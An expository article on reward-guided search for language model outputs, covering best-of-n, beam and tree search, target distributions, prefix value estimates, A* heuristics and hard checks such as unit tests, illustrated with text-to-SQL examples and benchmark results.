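# Rewards as search guides for language model generation: hard checks, logical constraints, soft scores and learned reward models

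## How a language model's output can be searched, and what a reward does

Reward-guided search is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several complete or partial answers to one request. A separate procedure gives each a number, called the reward, and a search algorithm uses these rewards to decide which answers to keep, continue or discard. The reward can come from a program that tests the answer, a formal grammar, a simple statistic such as how often the same answer appears, or a second model trained to score answers. The method suits tasks where a machine can check the result, especially mathematics and programming.

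Search is one of two common ways to use extra computation on a request. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes internal methods, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, from external methods, which sample several attempts and use a reward model to choose among them. External search can make up for a large difference in model size. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, reached about the same accuracy as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets when a learned reward model guided its search.

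The model whose outputs the search works on is the generator. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change during the search.

### Tokens, prefixes and the tree of continuations

A generator reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given the request and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A decoding rule picks a token and appends it, and the process repeats until the rule picks a marker that ends the text. An unfinished answer at any point along the way is a prefix. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, set out for a request $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens:

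$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Search depends on this randomness to produce different answers to choose between.

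The possible continuations of a request form a tree. The request is the root, each branch adds a token, each node is a prefix, and the leaves are finished answers. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, puts the number of continuations at roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of twenty tokens. No computer can check them all, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

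Following the generator's own probabilities narrows the search tree but doesn't reliably find the best output. Greedy decoding can miss a very probable sentence if that sentence starts with a less probable word. Token-level beam search, long used in machine translation, helps with this problem by keeping several of the most probable prefixes at each step. But it still ranks text by how likely the generator is to write it, so it can rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

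Most reward-guided searches therefore branch at units larger than the token, such as a line of reasoning, a line of code or a clause of a database query. At each node, the generator produces only a few of the many possible next steps. The search can choose only among these, so a correct answer that the generator practically never produces stays out of reach however good the reward is. The usual measure of this limit is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct.

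In classical search theory, a heuristic helps choose between nodes by estimating the lowest remaining cost from each node to a goal. A* is certain to find the lowest-cost solution, if there is one, as long as its heuristic never overestimates that remaining cost. Sharon points out that text has no natural step costs or remaining costs, so this guarantee does not carry over. For a language model, a heuristic is just an estimate of how good the finished answers reachable from a prefix are. The ideal heuristic would be the expected future reward.

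### Best-of-n

The simplest procedure scores only complete answers, not the partial ones inside the tree. The generator writes $n$ answers independently, the reward scores each, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. This takes $n$ generations and $n$ scorings, and the answers can be processed in parallel.

Best-of-n works with nearly any reward because it scores only finished answers. For the same reason, it generates every answer in full, even one that went wrong in its first line. With a pass/fail reward, it also needs a rule for choosing among the answers that pass. One common variant adds up the scores of candidates that reach the same final answer, so three fairly good solutions ending in 42 can beat one excellent solution ending in 17. *LATTS* (2025) calls this weighted vote best-of-n, so results reported under that name may not be comparable across papers.

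### Step-level beam search

Beam search scores unfinished answers and drops the weak ones early. It runs in rounds:

1. The generator writes $K$ candidate first steps.
2. The reward scores each resulting prefix.
3. The search keeps the $b$ best and discards the rest.
4. The generator writes several next steps for each survivor, which gives a new set of $K$ candidates, and the search returns to scoring.

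The number $b$ is the beam width. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses $N$ for the number of continuations per prefix, so $K = bN$ in every round after the first. With $b=4$ and $N=4$, each round produces 16 candidates and keeps 4. A ten-step answer then takes 160 generated steps, the same as 16 complete answers under best-of-n. Beam search generates most of those steps from prefixes that scored well, but it calls the reward 160 times instead of 16.

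The score at each round often comes from a process reward model, a learned model that rates each step of an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes this form of beam search as alternating between generating steps and evaluating them. The search does not return to discarded prefixes, so if a correct opening is scored too low and dropped in an early round, later rounds cannot recover it.

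Lookahead search partly protects against this. The generator continues each candidate step for $k$ more steps at temperature zero, and the reward for the extended text becomes the candidate's score. Setting $k=0$ gives ordinary beam search. In the example above, $k=3$ would add 48 generated steps to each round, which is considerable extra compute. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied best-of-n, beam search and lookahead search on competition mathematics and found that how well each method worked depended heavily on how hard the problem was for the generator.

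*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) observes that best-of-n is a beam search of depth one. Both procedures choose the answers with the top scores, so when the reward is imperfect, searching past a certain point makes the chosen answers worse. This failure is called over-optimisation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree in memory, records how well each branch has done, and can return to a branch it passed over earlier. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go, and it later became a core part of the Go program AlphaGo. The version for language models has no opponent and repeats four phases until the budget runs out.

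*Selection.* Starting at the root, the search walks down the tree. At each node $s$ it takes the action $a$ (the next step) that maximises the UCT formula, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward so far after taking $a$ at $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search took that action there, and $c$ is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The square root is large for actions the search has rarely tried. Suppose a node has had ten visits, seven to step A with an average reward of 0.6 and three to step B with an average of 0.5. With $c=1$, A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.38, so the search tries B again despite its lower average. With $c$ below about 0.33, it would choose A.

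*Expansion.* On reaching a node with untried continuations, the search has the generator write some and adds them to the tree.

*Simulation.* The generator completes the answer from a new node, which is called a rollout, and the reward scores the finished text.

In the backup step, the search passes the score back along the path to the root and updates each node's visit count and average score. Some systems record the best score found below a node instead of the average. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists averages or sums as typical for mathematics and the maximum as typical for code, where one program that passes the tests is enough.

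Rollouts make this procedure useful when a reward works only on finished answers, because the reward for a finished answer gives information about the prefixes that led to it. They take a lot of computation, since each rollout is a full completion and the same survey gives 16 to 128 rollouts as a usual range for a mathematics problem. Each round also depends on statistics from earlier rounds, so the rounds are harder to run in parallel than the independent samples of best-of-n.

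*Alpha-SQL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Its tree branches on seven kinds of action, including rephrasing the question, selecting the relevant tables, writing the query and revising it after an error. With an open 32-billion-parameter generator and no training for the task, the system correctly answered 69.7% of the development questions in BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark.

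### Rewards for searching and rewards for training

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's weights so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. That change affects every later request. In a search, the reward guides the choice between candidates for one request, and the system can discard it afterwards. Wei and colleagues argue that the shared name has obscured this difference in much of the literature.

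*ReToolSQL (2026)*, a text-to-SQL system, executes queries both to score them during training and to choose among them afterwards. In training, a query earns 0.5 points if it parses and executes, and 0.1 if it returns at least one non-empty cell. The maximum score is 3.8, most of which depends on the execution result. After training, the system samples several queries, runs them, groups those with identical results and returns a query from the largest group. This grouping doesn't change the model's weights or use a learned selector.

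A bad reward can do more harm in training than in a search, because it can worsen the model's general behavior rather than just one answer. However, training has the advantage that it can compare outputs with reference answers prepared beforehand, which a search on a new request doesn't have. Developers also use good answers found by search as training data, and a learned reward model must itself be trained before a search can use it.

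### Four kinds of reward

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the signals that can guide code generation by how much computation they need, whether they can be used at every token or only occasionally, and whether they give a pass-or-fail result or a score. If we also sort them by whether they require a model trained to judge the output, we get four kinds of signal.

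A **hard rule check** is a program that runs on an answer and returns pass or fail, such as a unit test or a proof checker. A **logical constraint** is a formal condition on the text, such as a grammar or a type system, that software can use to work out which tokens may come next. A **soft score** is a graded number obtained without training a model to judge answers, such as the share of tests passed or the agreement among samples. A **learned reward model** is trained on labelled or compared answers to predict how good an answer or a step is.

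| Kind | Output | Source | Works on | Cost of a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule check | pass or fail | computed | usually a finished answer | whatever the program takes to run |
| Logical constraint | permitted or forbidden | computed | every prefix | low for grammars, higher for conditions on meaning |
| Soft score | graded | computed | mostly finished answers | near zero for the generator's own probabilities; many samples for agreement |
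| Learned reward model | graded | learned | finished answers, or steps and prefixes, depending on training | one run of the judge, after paying once for training |

Whether a search procedure can use a reward depends mostly on whether the reward can be computed on a prefix, meaning an unfinished output. Beam search, for example, cannot use a test that runs only on complete programs unless it first completes each candidate. The next most important factor is whether the reward is graded, because a pass/fail reward can discard candidates but cannot rank those that pass.

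Learned models come in several forms. An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step. A value model takes a prefix and predicts the reward the finished answer will get.

The longer a signal takes to compute, the less often a search can use it. Software can check tens of thousands of possible next tokens against a grammar at once, but few other signals are that quick. Among the slower ones that Loula and colleagues measured, a validity check on partly written molecules took 0.3 milliseconds per token, while checking that the columns in a partial SQL query belong to the right tables took about 31 milliseconds.

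### The four rewards on one request

One of the requests in Loula and colleagues is "For each stadium, how many concerts are there?" The database comes from Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark, and *ACT-SQL* (2023) prints three sample rows from each table. The stadiums are Stark's Park, Somerset Park and Bayview Stadium. Of the three concerts, one took place at Stark's Park and two at Somerset Park. Suppose these rows are the whole database and the generator proposes four queries, written here for illustration:

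```
A  SELECT stadium.Name, COUNT(*)
   FROM concert JOIN stadium ON concert.Stadium_ID = stadium.Stadium_ID
   GROUP BY stadium.Stadium_ID

B  SELECT stadium.Name, COUNT(concert.concert_ID)
   FROM stadium LEFT JOIN concert ON concert.Stadium_ID = stadium.Stadium_ID
   GROUP BY stadium.Stadium_ID

C  SELECT COUNT(*) FROM concert

D  SELECT concert_Name, COUNT(*) FROM stadium GROUP BY Stadium_ID
```

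The logical constraint is the SQL grammar, which is applied during generation. For example, after `COUNT(` the grammar permits a star or a column name but not `FROM`, so the decoder sets the probability of `FROM` to zero. All four queries above are grammatical. The grammar that Loula and colleagues used also restricts names to tables and columns that exist somewhere in the database. Query D satisfies this restriction too, because `concert_Name` is a real column, though not in the table that D queries.

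The hard check runs each query. D fails with an error. A, B and C all run, but C answers a different question, returning only the number 3, the total for all stadiums together. C is a false positive, a wrong answer that passes the check. Whether a query runs is a proxy reward, a signal the search can compute in place of the true reward, which is whether the query gives the person what they asked for.

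The difference between A and B is subtler. A lists Stark's Park with one concert and Somerset Park with two, while B also lists Bayview Stadium with zero. A person who says "each stadium" may well want the zero included. Stadiums without concerts are a plausible case, since *STaR-SQL* (2025) works through another Spider question on the same tables, "Show the stadium names without any concert". Running the queries cannot show which reading is right.

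The soft score is agreement among sampled queries. Li and colleagues compute it by running a candidate $y$ and $N$ sampled queries $y_i$ on the database and taking the share of samples with the same result:

$$R(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{result of } y=\text{result of } y_i\right]$$

If six of ten samples return A's result, three return B's and one returns C's, the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Scoring by agreement ranks C last, which the hard check could not do. It also ranks A above B, but only because the generator writes A more often.

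The learned reward model takes the question, the database schema and a query, and returns a rating. Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, trained one to answer Yes or No to whether a query is correct, and used the probability of Yes as the score. Such a model could in principle rate B higher because of the word "each", but that depends on its training labels. In this paper, the labels came from comparing each query's results with those of the benchmark's reference query. If the reference queries leave out empty stadiums, the model will learn to favor queries that do the same.

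Tritto and colleagues also compared several of these signals by using each to select from the same candidates. A seven-billion-parameter model generated 32 queries for each of 1,534 BIRD questions, and a query counted as correct if its result matched the reference.

| How the query was chosen | Correct on BIRD |
|---|---|
| One query, no selection | 63.9% |
| Runs and returns a non-empty result | 66.0% |
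| Largest group with the same result | 67.0% |
| Learned reward model | 68.9% |
| Coverage: at least one of the 32 is correct | 80.6% |

A perfect judge would have gained almost 17 percentage points over a single query. The execution check achieved about an eighth of that gain and the learned model about a third. The learned model had an advantage because it had trained on the same benchmark's training questions, while the other methods needed no training. The accuracy measure is also imperfect, since a query that counted only concerts from 2014 onwards would match the reference on the sample rows above by chance.

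That comparison does not include the grammar. On Spider, with an eight-billion-parameter generator, Loula and colleagues found that the grammar raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%, and that also reweighting the finished queries by the column-and-table check raised it to 58.1%. Adding both sequential Monte Carlo, which repeatedly resamples the current prefixes, and a correction for the grammar's side effects raised accuracy to 62.0%.

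### Where the kinds overlap

The boundaries depend partly on how a search uses a signal. Sharon notes that a system can enforce a grammar token by token, or let the generator finish a step and then discard whatever fails to parse. The same rule acts as a logical constraint in the first case and a hard check in the second. The column-and-table check is also a mixed case. It passes or fails an unfinished query, but it is too slow to try on every possible next token, so Loula and colleagues run it only at the ends of clauses.

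Counting how many hard checks pass produces a soft score. A single unit test gives pass or fail, but the share of tests passed is a graded number, which Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, lists as a typical reward for code generation. Scoring SQL queries by their agreement also requires running them, so this soft score includes a hard check too.

The line between soft scores and learned reward models is the least clear, because a language model can act as a judge without being trained to. *JudgeSQL* (2025) uses both kinds of judge. It first prompts existing models to choose between SQL candidates, which gives a soft score under the definition above, and then trains a dedicated judge, which is a learned reward model. *SQL-o1* (2025) goes further and combines different signals in one score. It scores fragments of a query by the generator's own confidence, and the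 complete query by that confidence combined with feedback from running it.

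## Scoring an answer before it is finished

Beam search and tree search choose between prefixes, but most rewards can be computed only for finished answers. A query that breaks off after `SELECT stadium.Name, COUNT(`, for example, returns no result to compare. The search therefore needs to score each prefix by predicting the reward of the answers that could follow from it. Once we fix what kind of answers the search should produce, probability theory gives an exact formula for the best score. Evaluating that formula takes far too much computation, so practical searches approximate it.

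### The target distribution

One reasonable aim is to write as the generator does, but with good answers more common and bad ones rarer. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator writes the finished answer $x$ to a given request, and let $\Phi(x)$ be a score that is never negative. Loula and colleagues define the target distribution as

$$g(x)=\frac{p(x)\,\Phi(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}p(y)\,\Phi(y)$$

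Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a pass/fail check, $\Phi$ is 1 or 0, and $g$ is the generator's own distribution restricted to answers that pass. The simplest way to sample from $g$ is rejection sampling, which generates complete answers until one passes. $Z$ is then the share of answers that pass, so each success takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, or a thousand if one answer in a thousand passes.

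Graded rewards can be negative, so they usually enter through an exponential:

$$g(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the reward $r$ counts. Suppose 90% of the generator's answers are wrong and get reward 0, and the other 10% are right and get reward 1. Under $g$, the share of right answers rises to 45% with $\lambda=2$ and to 94% with $\lambda=5$.

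The exponential form is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose we may pick any distribution $q$ over answers. We want a high average reward but pay a penalty for moving away from the generator, measured by the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)]-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Substituting the definition of $g$ turns this into

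$$J(q)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g)\big)$$

Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, the maximum is at $q=g$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the generator as the prior and $e^{\lambda r}$ as the evidence. Under this prior, text that the generator would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very high, which helps keep the output fluent and varied. Some papers use $\lambda$ or $\beta$ for what is $1/\lambda$ here.

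### The ideal score of a prefix

To sample from $g$ one token at a time, we need the probability that $g$ gives to each prefix. For a prefix $s$, this is the sum over all its possible completions $c$:

$$g(s)=\sum_{c}g(sc)=\frac{p(s)}{Z}\sum_{c}p(c\mid s)\,\Phi(sc)=\frac{p(s)\,V(s)}{Z}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average of $\Phi$ over the completions that the generator itself would write from $s$. Dividing the probability of a longer prefix by that of the shorter one gives the rule for the next token $a$:

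$$g(a\mid s)=p(a\mid s)\,\frac{V(sa)}{V(s)}$$

So the sampler multiplies the generator's probability for each token by the score of the prefix it leads to, then rescales. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, with 20% of completions passing after one and 60% after the other. Then $V(s)=0.4$, and the tokens' probabilities change from 0.5 each to 0.25 and 0.75. Repeating this at every token produces finished answers distributed exactly as $g$.

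$V$ is the expected future reward. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive it for language models under the name "optimal twist". With the exponential target, $V$ averages $e^{\lambda r}$ rather than the reward. Taking $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log V(s)$, often called the soft value, converts it back to the reward's scale. The soft value is close to the average reward when $\lambda$ is small and approaches the highest reachable reward as $\lambda$ grows.

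An exact $V$ would save a lot of work. Suppose an answer has twenty steps, and the generator gets each step right half the time and can never recover from a mistake. Rejection sampling then needs about a million complete answers ($2^{20}$) per success. With $V$, the search can reject a wrong step immediately, so it needs about two tries per step, or forty in all. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the saving can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

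$V(s)$ is hard to compute exactly because it is a sum over every possible completion, and the number of completions grows exponentially with the remaining length. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even a single token exactly from the target requires such a sum.

### Sampling from the target or maximising the reward

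A search can instead aim for the single answer with the highest reward, however unlikely the generator is to write it. With a perfect pass/fail check this makes little difference to correctness, because every passing answer has the highest reward. With an imperfect graded reward it matters more. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, warn that pure maximisation can settle on unnatural text that the reward happens to overrate. They aim for the target distribution instead, a goal they call distribution matching, and write it in terms of an energy:

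$$E(x)=-\log p(x)-\lambda r(x),\qquad g(x)\propto e^{-E(x)}$$

An answer has low energy if the generator finds it plausible and the reward is high.

Their method, energy-based decoding, avoids scoring prefixes. It generates four complete answers and starts from the best one. In each round, it cuts the current answer at a random point, has the generator rewrite everything after the cut, and scores the new complete answer. The new answer always replaces the current one if it scores higher, and otherwise replaces it with probability $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in reward, measured in standard deviations of the first four rewards. With $\lambda=2$, the method accepts an answer that is one standard deviation worse about 14% of the time, whereas simple hill-climbing would never accept it. Over many rounds the answers come to follow $g$, though a short run only approximates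 it.

Energy-based decoding raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, from 8.8 to 44.5. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had a lot of room to improve. The baseline was ordinary generation, so the gain gives little evidence of whether sampling from the target beats maximising the same reward.

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, also score only complete answers. They add random noise to the generator's internal activations just before it computes token probabilities, score the resulting answers, and shift the average noise towards the values that led to high rewards. After several rounds the method returns the best answer found, so it uses the target distribution to guide a search for the highest reward.

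Best-of-n moves between the two aims as $n$ changes. With $n=1$ it samples from the generator, and with a very large $n$ it comes close to pure maximisation. Khalaf and colleagues study two variants that stay nearer to the target. Soft best-of-n picks one of the $n$ answers at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. Best-of-Poisson keeps the highest-scoring answer but draws $n$ at random. If the rewards of the generator's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson matches the target's average reward, and its KL divergence from the generator exceeds the target's by at most 0.007. A method that only selects among finished answers can therefore come very close to the ideal trade-off, but it has to generate every answer in full.

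### The best prefix depends on the budget

Suppose a search must choose between two prefixes. Every completion of prefix A gets a reward of 0.6. Completions of prefix B get a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. If the search can afford only one completion, A is better, with an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.3. If it can write $n$ completions and recognise the best one, B's expected reward becomes $1-0.7^n$:

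| Completions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.657 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.942 |

B is ahead from three completions onwards if the search has a proof checker or similar test that could pick out a single successful completion. A majority vote could not do this, and if B's failures all end in the same wrong answer, a vote among three completions is right only 21.6% of the time and a vote among nine only about 10%. Under the exponential target, raising $\lambda$ has a similar effect to raising the budget. B's soft value is 0.42 with $\lambda=1$ and 0.76 with $\lambda=5$, and it overtakes A's at about $\lambda=2.6$.

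A prefix score can take the budget into account directly. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, define the value of a prefix as the expected best reward from $N$ completions:

$$V_N(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le i\le N} r(sc_i)\right]$$

Their method avoids generating all $N$ completions for every prefix. It generates a few from each, fits the upper tail of a normal distribution to the highest rewards, and extrapolates to $N$. It then uses the rest of the budget to complete the prefix with the highest predicted value. In their experiments, a prefix was the first 100 tokens of an answer.

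They tested this on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with a one-billion-parameter generator and a budget of 500 completions. Choosing prefixes by the predicted maximum gave a total reward of 91.2, compared with 61.5 when choosing by the average. These totals add up scores from the same learned reward model that guided the search, so they show that the method finds answers with high scores from that model, but not necessarily that it solved more problems.

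The difference between average and maximum reward can make beam search fail even when its scores contain no errors. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example from strings of random bits, here ten bits long. Every string that starts with 1 gets a reward of 1/16. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last five bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after a first bit of 0 is therefore 1/32, half the average after a 1. Beam search that scores prefixes by their average reward drops every prefix that starts with 0, even with a width of 16, and ends with a reward of 1/16. Sampling in proportion to $p(x)r(x)$ gives an average reward of 0.375. Beam search does better in other cases, so neither method is always best for maximising reward.

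### Four ways to approximate the score

A search can approximate the ideal prefix score by checking the prefix directly, completing it, predicting its outcome with a trained model, or judging the quality of the steps so far. The type of reward determines which of these are possible.

| Approximation | Rewards that allow it | Cost per prefix | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental check | logical constraints; hard checks that can run on partial text | one check | ignores how likely the prefix is to succeed |
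| Rollouts | any reward for finished answers | several completions, each with a scoring | chance, especially when success is rare |
| Trained value model | any reward that can label enough training answers | one model run | prediction errors that build up over a long answer |
| Direct judgement | process reward models; language models prompted to judge | one model run | good steps may still lead nowhere |

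Soft scores fall into different rows among these. The generator's own probability can be computed at every prefix, but measuring agreement between final answers requires rollouts. An outcome reward model also needs rollouts, or a value model trained to predict its scores.

An incremental check can safely reject an unfinished answer only if no continuation could fix the failure. Loula and colleagues therefore require that once a prefix scores zero, every extension of it also scores zero. A grammar check meets this condition because no later token can repair an invalid opening. A test that compares a program's output with the expected output does not, because an unfinished program can fail it and still be correct once completed. Passing an incremental check means only that the check has found no error so far. If 90% of completions succeed from one prefix and 10% from another, both prefixes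 pass, so masking tokens on this basis can distort the generator's distribution.

Rollouts estimate $V$ by averaging the rewards of sampled completions. For a pass/fail reward with true success rate $v$, the standard error with $m$ rollouts is $\sqrt{v(1-v)/m}$. With a success rate of 30% and 16 rollouts, this is about 11 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 30% from 40%. If only 5% of completions succeed, there is a 44% chance that all 16 fail and the prefix gets an estimate of zero. Rollouts also require a lot of computation, since scoring 16 candidates with 16 rollouts each takes 256 completions per round.

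A value model moves this computation into training. Developers collect finished answers and their rewards, then train a model to predict the reward from each prefix by minimizing squared error. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction converges to the average reward over completions of that prefix, which is $V$ when the training target is $\Phi$.

Small errors in a value model can add up to large ones over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a generator that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, where any answer containing *c* fails. Correct sampling would write *a* and *b* equally often. If the value model overrates prefixes ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, that gives about 52 *a*'s instead of 50, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters, it gives about 5,238 instead of 5,000, almost five standard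 deviations too many.

Their algorithm, VGB, addresses this by letting the sampler backtrack. It moves randomly through the tree of prefixes, adding a token or deleting the last one with probabilities that depend on the value model and the generator. If the scores of finished answers are exact, the long-run distribution over those answers matches the target, even when the scores of prefixes are wrong. Backtracking also helps when the value model reacts one token too late to guide a choice, because its score can still show that the previous token was a mistake.

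Direct judgement rates the text written so far. In Tree of Thoughts, as Wei and colleagues describe it, a language model proposes several next steps, a prompted evaluator scores them, and the search keeps the best or abandons weak branches. A process reward model also scores steps, but it is trained on labelled steps. Neither score necessarily estimates $V$, because a correct step can lead to an approach the generator cannot finish, and the generator may later correct a wrong step.

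*GPRM* (2026) combines a learned judge with rollouts. At each step, the generator writes eight complete continuations, and the judge rates each candidate step together with the text that follows it. The search keeps a step that the judge rates as correct and repeats the process from there. The rating therefore reflects where a step leads, but a ten-step answer takes up to 80 completions. These get shorter as the answer grows.

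### A* and admissible heuristics

A* can guarantee a lowest-cost path because of the order in which it extends unfinished paths. It keeps them in a queue ordered by

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the path so far (unrelated to the target distribution above) and the heuristic $h(n)$ estimates the remaining cost. It repeatedly extends the path with the lowest $f$ and stops when a finished path reaches the front.

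The guarantee holds because $h$ never overestimates, a property called admissibility. Suppose a finished path with a cost of 10 reaches the front of the queue. Every other path has an $f$ of at least 10, and with an admissible heuristic $f$ never exceeds a path's final cost, so no unfinished path can have a lower final cost. *A* shortest string decoding for non-idempotent semirings* (2022) states the guarantee for heuristics that are also consistent, meaning they never overestimate the cost of reaching the next state.

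When the aim is a high score instead of a low cost, an admissible heuristic must never underestimate the score still reachable (*Exact Decoding on Latent Variable Conditional Models is NP-Hard*, 2014). An admissible score for prefix B is therefore at least 1, whatever the budget. Its average reward of 0.3 is not admissible, and averages over completions generally aren't. The same problem arose in speech recognition, where *Algorithms for Speech Recognition and Language Processing* lists searches that use an averaged estimate of the remaining cost among the non-admissible variants of A*.

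An incremental check that gives the top score to every prefix that has not yet failed is an admissible score for text, as long as it never rejects a prefix that could still succeed. But a bound this loose gives little guidance. After a mistake, a language model can usually still generate a correction and start again, so a correct answer remains possible, if unlikely, from almost any prefix. The highest reachable reward therefore barely differs between prefixes.

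Tighter bounds are possible when different paths lead to the same state. The 2014 paper labels sequences with a model that has this property, and its algorithm computes a bound for each state by scanning backwards from the end. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the text so far, so each prefix is a separate state and there is no small set of states to scan.

Researchers therefore often use the form of A* without its guarantee. *SCPRM* (2026), a method for answering questions from a knowledge graph, replaces costs with rewards and ranks paths by the reward collected so far plus an estimate of future reward. *A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) keeps costs. Its $h$ is one minus a process reward model's score for the prefix, and its $g$ is the sum of all past decreases in $h$.

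Under these definitions, a step that improves the reward model's score lowers $h$ and raises $g$ by the same amount, so $f$ stays the same. A step that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore gets the same $f$ as one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. Only a drop in the score changes $f$, so the search in effect prefers the prefixes whose scores have fallen least along the way.

The method still matched best-of-n and other baselines on two mathematics benchmarks, using up to three times fewer tokens and 30% fewer calls to the reward model. It also limits how many prefixes it keeps at each depth. Once it reaches that limit, it discards any new prefix at that depth regardless of its score, so it can lose the best answer even if the heuristic is admissible.

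## Hard rule checks: tests, answer matching and proof checkers

A hard rule check gives a definite pass or fail, unlike most of the prefix scores described so far, which are estimates. The usual checks are unit tests for code, answer matching for questions with a short final answer, and proof checkers for formal mathematics. The simplest search with such a check is rejection sampling, which generates answers until one passes. The quality of the result then depends on how often wrong answers pass and correct ones fail.

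### How the checks work

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. One task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A test could call the function with `[-1, 4, 6]` and expect `[4, 6]`. A program passes a test suite if it gives the expected output on every test. Crashing or exceeding the time limit counts as a failure.

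An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such checks, lists string rules, numerical tolerances and symbolic algebra as the usual methods. Symbolic algebra can show that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, which a plain string comparison would miss. A new question has no reference answer to guide a search, so developers use matchers mainly to score benchmarks and label training data.

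A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language. The user writes the theorem as a formal statement, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes this statement by the rules of the logic. The kernel needs no reference proof, so it can check a proof of an open problem in the same way as it checks a solution to a textbook exercise.

### Sampling until an answer passes

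Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=1\%$, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 500 give 99%. The average of this chance over all the problems in a benchmark is the coverage, which papers on code generation usually call pass@k. To estimate it for one problem, researchers generate $N$ answers, count the number $C$ that are correct, and compute the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $N$ include a correct one:

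$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If two of ten answers are correct, this gives 53% for $k=3$. The simpler formula gives 49% from the observed success rate of 20%, and its estimates are too low on average.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Its best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, where models try to fix real bugs in open-source software and each project's own tests check the fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which may have seen less code in training,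 solved none of the CodeContests problems with 10,000 attempts.

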